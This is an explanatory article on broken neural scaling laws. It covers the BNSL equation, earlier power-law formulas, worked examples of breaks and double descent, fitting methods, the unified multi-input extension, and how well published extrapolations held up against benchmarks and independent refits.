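# Broken neural scaling laws (BNSL)

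## The equation and the curves it was made to describe

A broken neural scaling law (BNSL) is an equation for how a neural network's performance changes with scale. Scale can mean the amount of training data, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or compute, the amount of calculation that training takes. The equation joins several power laws smoothly at places called breaks. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues proposed it in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) because the simpler formulas then in use could not produce some of the curves experimenters were finding. They presented a shorter version of the paper at ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference.

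A scaling curve plots a performance measure against a quantity the experimenter increases. The measure is often an error rate or a loss, which is a penalty that shrinks as the network's predictions improve. Researchers distinguish upstream performance, on the kind of data the network trained on, from downstream performance, on other tasks they test later.

People extrapolate these curves to predict performance at scales larger than any they have measured, mainly because large training runs are much more expensive than small ones. Comparing methods only at small scale is unreliable, since the best method there often performs worse than others at large scale. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) lists several practical uses for extrapolation: deciding how many samples to collect in fields where data are scarce, such as medicine; stopping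 unpromising training runs early; and searching for better network designs. Caballero and colleagues add AI safety, where researchers hope to predict new capabilities before anyone builds a system that has them.

### Power laws and four earlier formulas

The simplest scaling curves follow a power law, y = b x^(-c), where x is the scale, y is the error or loss, and b and c are positive constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

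log y = log b − c log x

This is the equation of a straight line in log x and log y with slope −c, so a power law appears as a straight line on a log-log plot, where equal steps along an axis represent multiplication by equal factors. With c = 0.1, each doubling of x cuts the error by about 7%, and halving the error requires increasing x about a thousandfold (2^10 = 1,024). With c = 0.5, quadrupling x halves the error.

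Real curves often depart from the line. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression, a simple classifier, on artificial data in which a random fifth of the labels are wrong, so no classifier can get its error below 20%. With few examples, the classifier does hardly better than guessing. With more, its error drops quickly, and with more still, the part of the error above 20% begins to follow a power law.

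They compared three formulas from earlier work, labelled M1 to M3, with their own, M4. The table lists all four, with positive constants, and the two derivatives that determine which shapes each can take.

| Name | Formula | First derivative | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | y = b x^(-c) | −bc x^(-c-1): always negative | bc(c+1) x^(-c-2): always positive |
| M2 | y = a + b x^(-c) | same as M1 | same as M1 |
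| M3 | y = a + b (1/x + d)^c | −bc x^(-2) (1/x + d)^(c-1): always negative | bc x^(-4) (1/x + d)^(c-2) (1 + c + 2dx): always positive |
| M4 | (y − y∞) / (y0 − y)^α = b x^(-c) | always negative | can change sign |

M2 adds a constant, a, for the error that remains at any scale. Caballero and colleagues trace it to a 1994 paper by Cortes and colleagues. In M3, the constant d makes the curve level off at large x. A variant that replaces 1/x + d with x + d and uses a negative exponent is flat at small x instead, but its derivatives have the same signs as M3's. M4 runs from y0, the score of random guessing, down to a limit y∞, and α controls how long it stays near y0. When α = 0, M4 reduces to M2.

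M1, M2 and M3 cannot produce double descent or an inflection point when their constants are positive. In double descent, error falls, rises and then falls again as scale grows, so the slope, or first derivative, has to change sign twice. At an inflection point, a curve changes from bending one way to bending the other, so the second derivative has to change sign. Every factor in the formulas' derivatives is positive, apart from a minus sign in front of the first derivative. The first derivative is therefore always negative and the second always positive, so the curves fall ever more slowly.

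Both shapes appear in experiments. Caballero and colleagues point to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, whose loss on translation shows double descent as the network gets wider. Their example of an inflection point is a transformer learning to add four-digit numbers, which improves late and abruptly as the training set grows. M3 can have an inflection point on a log-log plot, but not on linear axes.

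M4 takes a separate argument, because its formula gives x in terms of y. Between y∞ and y0 the left-hand side grows as y grows, while the right-hand side shrinks as x grows. Each value of y therefore belongs to exactly one x, and y can only fall. Double descent would need the same error to occur at several scales, so M4 rules it out. An inflection point is possible, though. Caballero and colleagues give the case α = 1, b = 1, c = 2, y0 = 3/4 and y∞ = 1/4, which works out as

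y = 1/4 + 1 / (2(1 + x²))

The second derivative is (3x² − 1)/(1 + x²)³, which is negative below x = 1/√3 (about 0.58) and positive above it. The error falls slowly from the guessing level at first, then increasingly fast until x reaches 0.58, and then more slowly again.

### The BNSL equation

The broken neural scaling law is

y = a + b x^(-c0) × ∏ [1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i)]^(-c_i f_i)

where the sign ∏ means that one multiplies together the bracketed factors for i = 1, 2 and so on up to n. Here n is the number of breaks, which divide the curve into n + 1 segments. With n = 0 there are no such factors and the equation is M2. The other constants have these meanings:

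- a is the limit that y approaches as x grows without bound, provided the last segment is a falling one.
- b sets the height of the curve on a log-log plot, much as an intercept does for an ordinary straight line.
- c0 sets the steepness of the first segment, whose slope is −c0. If the smallest networks only guess, the curve starts flat: c0 is then 0, and b is the guessing score minus a.
- c_i is the change in steepness at break i. A positive value makes the curve fall faster after the break; a negative one makes it fall more slowly, or rise.
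- d_i is the value of x at which break i occurs.
- f_i is the sharpness of break i. A smaller f gives a more abrupt break, with straighter segments on either side.

That makes 3n + 3 constants to estimate from data: six for one break, nine for two.

Logarithms show why the segments come out nearly straight. Moving a to the left-hand side first,

log(y − a) = log b − c0 log x − ∑ c_i f_i log[1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i)]

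where ∑ adds up one term for each break. The first two terms on the right are the straight line of an ordinary power law. Now take a single term of the sum. Far below the break, x/d_i is small, its power is close to zero, and the logarithm of 1 plus almost nothing is almost zero, so the term disappears. Far above the break, the 1 is negligible, f_i cancels, and the term becomes c_i (log x − log d_i), another straight line. Each term thus works like a hinge that leaves the line alone before its break and tilts it by −c_i afterwards. After the first break the slope is −(c0 + c1), after the second −(c0 + c1 + c2), and so on.

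Each break is rounded, and f determines how much. Differentiating the term shows that half of the change in slope has happened at x = d_i. For a break well separated from its neighbours, the middle 80% of the change happens while x grows by a factor of 81^f, which is 81 when f = 1 and about 1.55 when f = 0.1.

The straight segments appear in a plot of y − a, not of y. A plot of raw y flattens as y nears a, and this flattening is easy to mistake for a break.

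Several older formulas are special cases of BNSL. M3 is a BNSL with one break at x = 1/d, a fixed sharpness of f1 = 1, and c1 = −c0, so that its second segment is flat. The M4 example above is a BNSL with a = 1/4, b = 1/2, c0 = 0, c1 = 2, d1 = 1 and f1 = 1/2. Unlike these formulas, BNSL allows more than one break, and the slope after a break can be chosen separately from its sharpness.

There is some evidence that f is worth keeping as a free parameter. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the equation to several inputs that vary at once, such as network size and training time. In one test, a small network was trained to tell whether a hidden set of 4 bits out of 40 contained an odd number of ones. A version of the equation with f free fitted and extrapolated the results well, but a version with f fixed at 1 was visibly wrong over part of the range.

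### A curve with one break

Take a = 0, b = 1, c0 = 0.1, c1 = 0.4, d1 = 1,000 and f1 = 0.1. The equation becomes

y = x^(-0.1) × [1 + (x/1,000)^10]^(-0.04)

At x = 10, the bracket is almost exactly 1, and y is 10^(-0.1), or about 0.79. At x = 1,000, the bracket is exactly 2, which lowers y by just under 3%, to 0.49. At x = 100,000, the bracket is about 10^20. Raising it to the power −0.04 gives 0.158, and multiplying by x^(-0.1) = 0.316 gives y = 0.050.

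| x | First power law alone | With the break |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.050 |

The log-log slope goes from −0.1 to −0.5. A tenfold increase in x cuts y by 21% well before the break and by 68% well after it. A straight line drawn through the first two points and extended to x = 100,000 would overestimate the error by a factor of six.

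Most of the bend lies between x = 800 and x = 1,250. At x = 500, halfway to the break, the bracket lowers y by only 0.004%, far less than the noise in any ordinary experiment. If f1 were 1, making the break gentler, and everything else stayed the same, y at x = 500 would be 15% below the first power law. How early a break becomes visible therefore depends heavily on its sharpness.

### Two breaks and double descent

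A curve rises wherever the running total of the c's is negative. If c0 = 0.5, c1 = −0.8 and c2 = 0.7, the total is 0.5 on the first segment, −0.3 on the second and 0.4 on the third. The slopes are therefore −0.5, +0.3 and −0.4. The error falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent.

For example, if a = 0, b = 1, the breaks are at 100 and 10,000, and both f's equal 0.1, the error falls from 1 at x = 1 to 0.11 at x = 100. It then rises to 0.38 at x = 10,000 before falling to 0.16 at x = 100,000 and 0.063 at x = 1,000,000. An experimenter who stopped at x = 10,000 would have good reason to think that scaling had made performance worse, even though the error at x = 1,000,000 is the lowest of these values.

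The equation can describe that recovery only if it includes the second break. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that a BNSL whose last segment rises keeps rising forever, although most real curves eventually turn down again. In the example, leaving out the second break gives a predicted error of about 1.6 at x = 1,000,000, 25 times too high.

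The abrupt turns in this example simplify the arithmetic, but real turns are probably more gradual. In the 2026 paper, Caballero and colleagues report that changes of direction always seem to follow a sum of two power laws, one falling and one rising. Such a sum is still a one-break BNSL, but the change in slope determines its sharpness, which is otherwise a free parameter. When the slope turns from −0.5 to +0.3, f is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the bend spreads over a factor of about 240 in x.

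### Where the form came from

Caballero and colleagues took the idea from astrophysics, where smoothly broken power laws are common. They cite *Direct detection of a break in the teraelectronvolt cosmic-ray spectrum* (Ambrosi, An and colleagues, 2017), which used a satellite detector to measure how the number of high-energy electrons and positrons arriving from space falls as their energy increases. A single power law fitted the measurements poorly. A smoothly broken one fitted much better, with the exponent steepening from about 3.1 to about 3.9 near 0.9 teraelectronvolts. The physicists fixed the smoothness of the break in advance and had measurements on both sides of it, whereas people forecasting neural network performance often have to estimate the smoothness without data from beyond the break.

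A one-break equation had also appeared in machine learning itself. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, studied transformers that trained first on ordinary text and then on Python code. They worked out how much extra Python data the earlier training was worth, and substituted that amount into an older formula for the loss. Seen as a function of the number of parameters N alone, the result has the form

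loss = [A N^(-p) + B N^(-q)]^r

If p is larger than q, the first term dominates in small networks and the second in large ones, so the log-log slope shifts from −pr to −qr. With a constant added for the error that remains at any scale, the equation is as flexible as a BNSL with one break. But Hernandez and colleagues derived it by substitution and never fitted it to data. Caballero and colleagues also note that its break applies only to the number of parameters, and that Hernandez and colleagues did not recognise it as a broken power law or consider several breaks.

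### What a good fit proves

A close fit by a BNSL shows very little on its own. Caballero and colleagues say that with enough segments a BNSL can fit any smooth curve of one variable well. The 2026 paper explains why mathematically. In logarithms, the equation without its constant a has the same structure as a neural network with one hidden layer and one hidden unit per break, and classical theorems show that such networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range to any desired accuracy. A BNSL that passes through every measured point may therefore do so only because it has many breaks. Caballero and colleagues add that a few breaks are often enough in practice.

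Even formulas with few constants have this problem. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted M2, which has only three, to the error of an image classifier trained on up to 500 million examples. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 matched the measurements almost equally well. An exponent of 0.24 fit best, but 0.40 best predicted the error beyond a billion examples. They concluded that researchers should judge a scaling formula by how well it predicts held-out points, which are measurements at larger scales that aren't used in the fitting. Caballero and colleagues adopted the same test, and every plot of a fitted curve in their paper includes at least one held-out point.

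## Fitting the curve and choosing the number of breaks

Before testing a BNSL on held-out points, researchers have to estimate its constants, which is harder than fitting a straight line. A formula gives the best straight line directly, but fitting a BNSL requires a numerical search, and quite different combinations of floor, slopes and breaks can fit the same measurements almost equally well.

### Fitting with a fixed number of breaks

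Caballero and colleagues fit the curve with two routines from SciPy, a free library for scientific computing. The first is a grid search, which tries a coarse set of values for every constant and keeps the combination with the smallest error. The second, non-linear least squares, starts from that combination and adjusts all the constants together until the error stops falling. The grid search comes first because least squares can get stuck if it starts from a bad combination, settling on one that has a smaller error than similar combinations but is far from the best. With ten values per constant, the grid has a million combinations for a one-break curve, which has six constants, and a billion for a two-break curve, which has nine.

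Both steps minimise the mean squared logarithmic error, the average of (log y − log ŷ)² over the fitting points, where y is the measured value and ŷ is the value on the curve. Caballero and colleagues also use the square root of this error, the root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE), to score extrapolations. RMSLE measures relative error, so an RMSLE of 0.05 means that predictions are typically about 5% off, whether the true value is 0.8 or 0.008.

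For numerical stability, Caballero and colleagues add 1 to both y and ŷ before taking logarithms during fitting. Predictions of 0.75 for a true value of 0.5 and 0.03 for a true value of 0.02 are both 50% too high, but with the added 1 the first miss counts about 250 times as much. The largest runs usually have the smallest y, so the points nearest the extrapolation get the least weight. In the 2026 paper, Caballero and colleagues add only 10^(-16), so misses of the same proportion count equally.

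### Choosing the number of breaks

Fitting error can't be used to choose the number of breaks, n, because adding a break never makes the best fit worse. A curve with an extra break can match the curve without it by setting that break's change in slope to zero. Caballero and colleagues instead set aside the last few fitting points, those at the largest scales, as a validation set. They fit curves with different values of n to the remaining points and keep the n that best predicts the validation set. They don't use the held-out test points to choose n. In the 2026 paper, they then return the validation points to the fitting data, so that the final curve is fitted to everything except the test points. The procedure is also useful because a break with a small change in slope is hard to see.

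It is sometimes better to discard some of the data before fitting. Suppose a curve has a very sharp break early on and a very gradual one later. Well above the sharp break, its factor in the equation is effectively an ordinary power law, which only changes the height and slope of the line. The points above the break already determine both, so keeping the points below it means estimating three more constants for little or no gain in the forecast. Caballero and colleagues recommend cropping those early points and fitting a one-break curve to the rest. The validation set can also be used to choose where to crop.

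Points before a break still help when there are few points after it. In some of the accurate extrapolations that Caballero and colleagues report, only one fitting point lies beyond the last break. One is from distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. A single point can't determine a slope, so the missing information must have come from the earlier points. That is possible if the break is gradual, because the curve starts to bend well before it.

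### Seven points for six constants

Holding back points for validation requires enough remaining points to fit the curve. OpenAI published results for GPT-3, a 2020 language model, at eight model sizes. Caballero and colleagues fitted one-break curves to the seven smaller sizes and, on several language tasks, accurately predicted performance at the eighth, which was more than ten times larger than the seventh.

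With six constants and seven points, a close fit is weak evidence, and nearly all the evidence comes from whether the curve predicts the eighth point. Seven points also can't settle how many breaks there are, because they are too few to determine the nine constants of a two-break curve. Even testing a single break by validation is impractical, since setting aside two points leaves five to estimate six constants. Outside knowledge can reduce the number of constants to estimate. If the smallest models only guess and the score from guessing is known, c0 is 0 and b follows from a, which leaves four constants.

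Caballero and colleagues also say they chose GPT-3 tasks on which results varied little between seeds, that is, between training runs with different random starting points. On many other tasks the variation is much larger when model size is on the horizontal axis, and an accurate extrapolation needs considerably more than seven points. Someone with one training run per size can't measure this variation, so they can't easily tell which kind of task they have. More points require more compute, so Caballero and colleagues worry that large companies will be able to forecast better than universities.

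### How a bad fit reveals itself

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking the residuals, the gaps between the measurements and the curve. If they look like noise, the formula may be adequate, but if they are positive over one stretch and negative over the next, it may be missing a change of regime. The text also warns that a wrong floor distorts the exponents. The log-log slope of the loss y equals the log-log slope of y − a, where a is the floor, multiplied by (y − a)/y. Where the floor makes up half of the loss, ignoring it therefore halves the measured exponent.

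The fitted constants can also be informative. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) trained models to predict, in encoded form, what a robot's cameras will see after a given series of movements. The models had between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, and the runs used from 2 × 10^19 to 9.5 × 10^22 floating-point operations of training compute. The paper fitted several formulas to 47 checkpoints (saved versions) of models with up to 2 billion parameters, and held out 33 checkpoints of the two larger sizes. It did this for two sets of test scenes: DROID, recorded with a real robot arm, and RoboCasa, which consists of simulated kitchens.

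| | DROID | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| BNSL: fitted position of the break, d | 3.15 × 10^19 | 2.60 × 10^36 |
| BNSL: fitted sharpness, f | 0.65 | 3.11 |
| Held-out error, power law with floor | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Held-out error, one-break BNSL | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| Held-out error, second-order power law | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |

The RoboCasa break is at about 10^36 operations, 27 trillion times the compute of the largest run. The data don't locate the break, so its position isn't a forecast that anything will happen at that scale. So far below a break, the bracket in the equation is very close to 1, and d and c1 affect the curve almost entirely through the product c1 × d^(-1/f). Multiplying d by 1,000 and c1 by about 9 would give practically the same curve over the whole range of the experiment. The fitted c1 of about 25,000 confirms that the break is poorly determined, since the exponents in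 ordinary scaling laws are usually below 1.

The fit has captured a gradual steepening across all the runs, with no straight segment on either side of the break. The formula with the best predictions was a second-order power law, L = E + A C^(α − γ ln C), which describes the same steepening with fewer constants. Its exponent changes steadily with compute C, and it has no break. The BNSL still halved the error of the plain power law, so a meaningless break position doesn't necessarily ruin a short extrapolation. On DROID, the fitted break is at only 1.6 times the compute of the smallest run, which leaves little data to determine the first slope.

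Zholus and colleagues chose their scaling law by its error on the held-out models. This left no unused points to test the chosen law, so its held-out error is probably a little too low. Choosing the law on a separate validation set avoids this problem.

### Broken or unbroken?

Another way to choose between formulas is an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes every constant. Großmann, Grunert and Runge (*Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, 2026) used one to study networks that predict how metals respond to light. They trained three kinds of network on seven datasets of 2,500 to 160,000 materials, with three random starts each. Separately, they varied the number of parameters from about 100,000 to 100 million. They compared four formulas: a power law, a power law with a floor, and two broken power laws, one with an adjustable height and one without.

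Their criterion, the AICc, is a version of the Akaike information criterion for small samples. For m points and k constants it is

AICc = m ln(mean squared error) + 2k + (2k² + 2k)/(m − k − 1)

and the lowest score wins. With seven points, the charge is 7 for two constants, 14 for three and 28 for four. For the six constants of a full one-break BNSL the last term divides by zero, so the criterion can't score it. The broken power laws in the comparison have only three or four constants.

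The three-constant broken form scored best for scaling with dataset size on all three networks. On one of them it scored −57.7, against −36.2 for the plain power law (lower is better). The exponent rose from 0.15–0.18 on small datasets to 0.38–0.42 on large ones, with the break at roughly 27,000 to 52,000 materials, so extrapolating from the small datasets would have underestimated the benefit of more data. For scaling with the number of parameters, the power law with a floor scored best on two networks, and improvement largely stopped beyond about 5 million parameters. A broken form scored slightly better on the third network (−56.1 against −54.7), but Großmann and colleagues used the power law with a floor there too so that they could compare the networks.

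The steepening with more data looks well supported, because the four-constant broken form also beat both unbroken ones on every network. The constants are less certain. In BNSL terms, the winning form fixes a at 0 and f at 1, and makes its two power laws meet at a loss of 1, so the position of the break depends partly on the units of the loss. With f = 1, the middle 80% of the bend spans a factor of 81 in dataset size, but the datasets span a factor of only 64. At the largest dataset the fitted curve has an exponent of about 0.35 and is still steepening, so the higher exponents describe a segment that the experiment never fully reached.

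The break also depended on network size. When Großmann and colleagues varied data and parameters together, networks with about a million parameters followed a single power law in the amount of data. Larger networks showed the break, and the smallest began to level off at around 40,000 materials. A curve fitted at one network size may therefore be wrong for another.

### Several quantities at once

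The Unified Neural Scaling Law (UNSL), which Caballero and colleagues published in May 2026, addresses this by fitting one formula to all the inputs together. Its main building block extends the BNSL. For two inputs, such as the number of parameters N and the amount of data D, and one break that makes the surface steeper, it is

K = b N^(-p0) D^(-q0) × [1 + (N^p1 D^q1 / d)^(1/f)]^(-f)

When a BNSL has two inputs, network size N and amount of data D, its straight segments become flat planes on logarithmic axes, and the break becomes the line where two planes meet. This line lies where N^p1 D^q1 = d, so the break in one input moves when the other changes. If p1 and q1 are equal, doubling the network's size halves the amount of data at which the break occurs.

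Other terms cover situations that this block handles badly:

- Bottleneck terms each depend on a single input. If the dataset stays small while the network grows, the block K may shrink towards zero, but the term for data remains and limits the improvement.
- Ceilings stop the predicted error from rising above a limit such as the score of random guessing. The formula combines a term R with a ceiling g as 1/(1/R + 1/g), which is close to R when R is small and never exceeds g.
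- An overfitting term raises the error when a network trains on the same examples many times. It is negligible if the network sees each example only once.
- A term for training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), raises the error when they are too large.

The last two can make performance worse as an input grows. The formula adds them to the rest because, as mentioned earlier, curves that change direction seem to follow the sum of a falling and a rising power law:

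y − a = b x^(-c0) + g x^h

Taking the first term outside a bracket gives

y − a = b x^(-c0) × [1 + (g/b) x^(c0 + h)]

This is a BNSL with one break. The slope changes from −c0 to +h, so c1 = −(c0 + h). In the BNSL equation the bracket has the exponent −c1 f1, which must equal 1 here, so f1 = −1/c1. Matching the terms inside the brackets gives d1 = (b/g)^(1/(c0 + h)). The curve therefore has five constants instead of six.

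The rule f1 = −1/c1 makes small changes in slope very gradual. If the slope changes by 2, f1 is 0.5 and the middle 80% of the bend covers a factor of 9 in x. If it changes by 0.4, f1 is 2.5 and the middle 80% covers a factor of about 59,000. The lowest point of the curve is at d1 × (c0/h)^(1/(c0 + h)), which is not exactly at the break. When the slope goes from −0.5 to +0.3 (c0 = 0.5, h = 0.3), the lowest point is at 1.9 times d1.

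Some researchers use such a sum even where the curve never turns. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) compared training algorithms by fitting L = a + bC^(-c) + eC^(-f) to the loss of language models, with the same floor a for every algorithm. Here f is an exponent, not the sharpness. The power law with the smaller exponent dominates at large scale, so this form can describe a curve that becomes shallower but not one that becomes steeper, as the curve for metals does.

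### How well the unified law predicts

Caballero and colleagues compared UNSL with older formulas and with three reduced versions of UNSL. UNSL gave the best extrapolation on 14 of 23 vision tasks (60.87%) and 8 of 9 language tasks (88.89%). The language percentage in particular is based on few tasks.

The reduced versions show where the advantage comes from. A1 is the building block K alone, with as many breaks as needed. A2 adds the floor and the bottleneck terms, A3 also adds the ceilings and the term for training settings, and the full UNSL adds overfitting. The table gives the RMSLE on held-out points in the tests with three inputs. The first column gives results for a formula that Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023 for training on repeated data.

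| Task | 2023 formula | A1 | A2 | A3 | UNSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising bird species | 0.265 | 0.074 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| ImageNet (everyday images) | 0.254 | 0.046 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Language | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

With enough breaks, A1, A2, A3 and UNSL can all approximate the same surfaces as closely as one likes. UNSL's lower errors must therefore come from building in the shapes that real results tend to have, which would otherwise have to be inferred from limited data, rather than from greater flexibility. Its advantage is less consistent with two inputs, where a reduced version beat UNSL on 9 of 21 vision tasks.

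Because there are so many constants to fit, Caballero and colleagues run the fit from 20 random starting points and add a small penalty on large exponents. They also choose the validation set so that no remaining fitting point exceeds a validation point in every input at once. Otherwise, the validation set might test interpolation instead of extrapolation.

UNSL did less well in the robotics study. Zholus and colleagues used a simplified version with one break per component, which still had 19 constants to estimate from 47 checkpoints. Its held-out error was 0.0014 on DROID, higher than the BNSL's, and 0.0057 on RoboCasa, higher than even the plain power law's. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because UNSL predicted each checkpoint from its model size and amount of data, while the other formulas used only total compute.

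## How well the extrapolations have held up

### The 2022 benchmark

Caballero and colleagues first compared BNSL with the older formulas on a public benchmark that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had released with M4. The benchmark contains 72 scaling curves for image classification and 20 for language, all with the amount of training data on the horizontal axis.

The image curves come from six networks with between 32 million and 494 million parameters. Each network trained on portions of JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million labelled images, and then classified pictures from four other datasets after seeing 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples of each class. The language curves consist of ten results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and the losses of five language models and five translation models.

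The benchmark splits each curve at half its largest scale. Researchers fit a formula to the points below the split and calculate the RMSLE on the points above it. The longest extrapolation is therefore only a factor of two.

Caballero and colleagues found that BNSL had the lowest error on 69.44% of the image tasks (50 of 72) and 75% of the language tasks (15 of 20). The next best formulas were M4 for images, which came first on 13.89%, and M1 and M3 for language, which came first on 10% each. The table gives the RMSLE for one clear success and one clear failure, both with 10 examples per class.

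| Formula | ImageNet, large residual network (BiT/101/3) | Caltech101, small MLP mixer (MiX/B/16) |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.127 | 0.135 |
| M2 | 0.127 | 0.135 |
| M3 | 0.074 | 0.135 |
| M4 | 0.031 | 0.192 |
| BNSL | 0.0067 | 0.204 |

On ImageNet, BNSL's predictions were typically off by less than 1%, compared with 3% for M4. On Caltech101, they were off by about 20%, and a plain power law did better.

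Caballero and colleagues looked at plots of the failures and suggested that the extrapolations failed because the largest point used for fitting seemed to lie near or before a break, and there were too few points for the fitting routine to distinguish a real break from noise. They explain the poor results on BIG-Bench the same way. The explanation is plausible, but they reached it by eye after seeing the held-out points, which someone making a real forecast wouldn't have.

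BNSL failed most often on Caltech101, where it was best on only 8 of 18 tasks and tied for best on one more. It was best on 16 of 18 tasks with bird species, 15 of 18 with ImageNet and 11 of 18 with CIFAR-100. Five of the six Caltech101 curves for MLP mixers have errors between 0.15 and 0.21. The 72 tasks are not fully independent, because the same six networks produced all of them.

The claims about BNSL's advantage became more modest over time. In the abstract of a 2022 workshop version, Caballero and colleagues wrote that its extrapolations "often are an order of magnitude more accurate" than those of other formulas. In later versions they wrote "considerably more accurate", which the published errors support better. BNSL's error was at least ten times smaller than M1's on 14 of the 18 ImageNet tasks. But it was at least ten times smaller than the error of the best of the four older formulas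 on only one of the 92 tasks, a translation model (0.0014 against 0.0205). The table lists a spread of zero for that result, which suggests it was calculated from a single held-out point.

### Longer extrapolations

A twofold extrapolation is short for anyone planning a much larger training run, so Caballero and colleagues also show some longer ones, including one for MLP mixers on ImageNet that reaches more than ten times the largest dataset used in the fit. Their appendix adds dozens of curves from other researchers' experiments in fields from robotics to chemistry, and BNSL predicts the held-out points well in nearly all of them.

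These examples show that the equation fits many kinds of data, but they are weaker evidence about forecasting than the benchmark results. Caballero and colleagues chose the curves themselves, the results were already public, and most of the plots include no rival formula. They compare BNSL with M3 in two cases, both for image classifiers with increasing training compute. BNSL's error is 0.0088 and M3's is 0.0147 in the first case, and they are 0.0054 and 0.0057 in the second. The first difference is about as large as the stated uncertainties, and the second is much smaller.

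Some of the curves also have very few points. One plots a language model's reading comprehension against the length of text it can take in, at four lengths. Holding out even one point leaves three to fit the six constants of a one-break BNSL. Many different BNSLs pass through any three points and predict different values for the fourth, so a correct prediction there is weak evidence for the equation.

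Caballero and colleagues also fitted BNSLs to two published double-descent experiments with translation transformers and predicted the held-out losses well. This is an advantage over M1 to M4, which can't produce double-descent curves. However, the curve for networks of increasing width has two breaks, and locating the second required measurements in which the loss had already risen and at least begun to level off. The example therefore shows that BNSL can extrapolate a recovery that has begun, but not that it can predict double descent from the initial fall.

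### GPT-4

The longest extrapolation is to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Caballero and colleagues fitted a BNSL to smaller models and accurately predicted GPT-4's loss, although GPT-4 used more than 100,000 times as much training compute as the largest model in the fit. The loss measures how well a model predicts the next word in OpenAI's internal code, which wasn't in the training data.

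The BNSL extrapolation to GPT-4 was made after GPT-4's result was public. Its data come from a plot in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which shows the result alongside the curve OpenAI had already used to predict it. That curve was a power law plus a constant, L(C) = aC^b + c, which is M2, or a BNSL without breaks. OpenAI fitted it to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results.

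The BNSL fit left a gap at least ten times as large as OpenAI's. M2 describes this curve well, so the result can't show that breaks are useful. It shows only that BNSL's extra constants don't necessarily make a forecast inaccurate when the data have little noise. OpenAI chose to predict loss partly because it is less noisy than other measures.

OpenAI also made a harder prediction, about how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in a test called HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. To make them, it fitted a power law for the average logarithm of the pass rate to results from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. Caballero and colleagues report no test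 of BNSL in which predictions were recorded before the result existed.

### Refits by other researchers

Lee and colleagues repeated the benchmark comparison in 2025 and added new data. Their own alternative to BNSL, NSL-PFN, is a transformer trained on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves. Given the start of a real curve, it outputs probabilities for different values at larger scales, whereas an ordinary BNSL fit gives a single curve with no indication of its uncertainty.

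The table compares the average RMSLE of the fits Caballero and colleagues published with the average Lee and colleagues obtained on the same benchmark, as a check on the original results.

| Task group (number of curves) | M4 | BNSL, original fits | BNSL, Lee and colleagues' fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (18) | 0.0158 | 0.0059 | 0.0121 |
| Bird species (18) | 0.0302 | 0.0158 | 0.0242 |
| CIFAR-100 (18) | 0.0315 | 0.0278 | 0.0351 |
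| Caltech101 (18) | 0.0886 | 0.0769 | 0.0911 |
| BIG-Bench (10) | 0.0123 | 0.0068 | 0.0164 |
| Translation (5) | 0.0208 | 0.0099 | 0.0184 |
| Language modelling (5) | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 |

M4's averages are nearly identical in the two papers, so the curves and splits are almost certainly the same. But BNSL's errors are 1.2 to 2.4 times as high in the later fits. Its average error on the image tasks was 24% below M4's in the original fits but only 2% below in the later ones (0.0406 against 0.0415), where M4 did better on four of the seven groups.

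The difference probably comes from how each group searched for the constants and chose the number of breaks. Someone who fits a BNSL with their own code may not match the original accuracy.

The next table gives the average RMSLE for all the data in Lee and colleagues' study. The language row includes 24 additional curves from small GPT-style models. Lee and colleagues took 192 curves from ColPret, a large collection of results from training language models.

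| Data (number of curves) | M4 | BNSL | NSL-PFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image benchmark (72) | 0.0415 | 0.0406 | 0.0280 |
| Language (44) | 0.0249 | 0.0223 | 0.0194 |
| ColPret (192) | 0.0410 | 0.0998 | 0.0271 |
| Double descent (16) | 0.0910 | 0.0468 | 0.0335 |

BNSL was clearly the best of the five formulas on double descent, as one would expect from its shape. On ColPret it was the worst, behind even the plain power law (0.0732), though a few very bad fits may account for much of its average error there. When Lee and colleagues averaged over many plausible BNSLs instead of using the single best fit, the error on ColPret fell to 0.0690, but the error on the image benchmark rose to 0.0645.

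NSL-PFN had the lowest average error in all four rows, though BNSL beat it on the five translation curves. NSL-PFN is also much faster because it doesn't have to search for constants.

The robotics study by Zholus and colleagues is another independent test. BNSL's error on the larger models was roughly half the plain power law's, but a second-order power law did better still. The formulas' estimates of the lowest achievable error differed much more. For the simulated kitchens, the estimate was 0.075 from the plain power law and about 0.17 from both BNSL and the second-order law, even though BNSL and the plain power law differed in accuracy by only about 0.002 on the held-out models. Accurate predictions for models a few times larger than the fitted ones are therefore weak evidence of where improvement will end.

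### Flat and rising data

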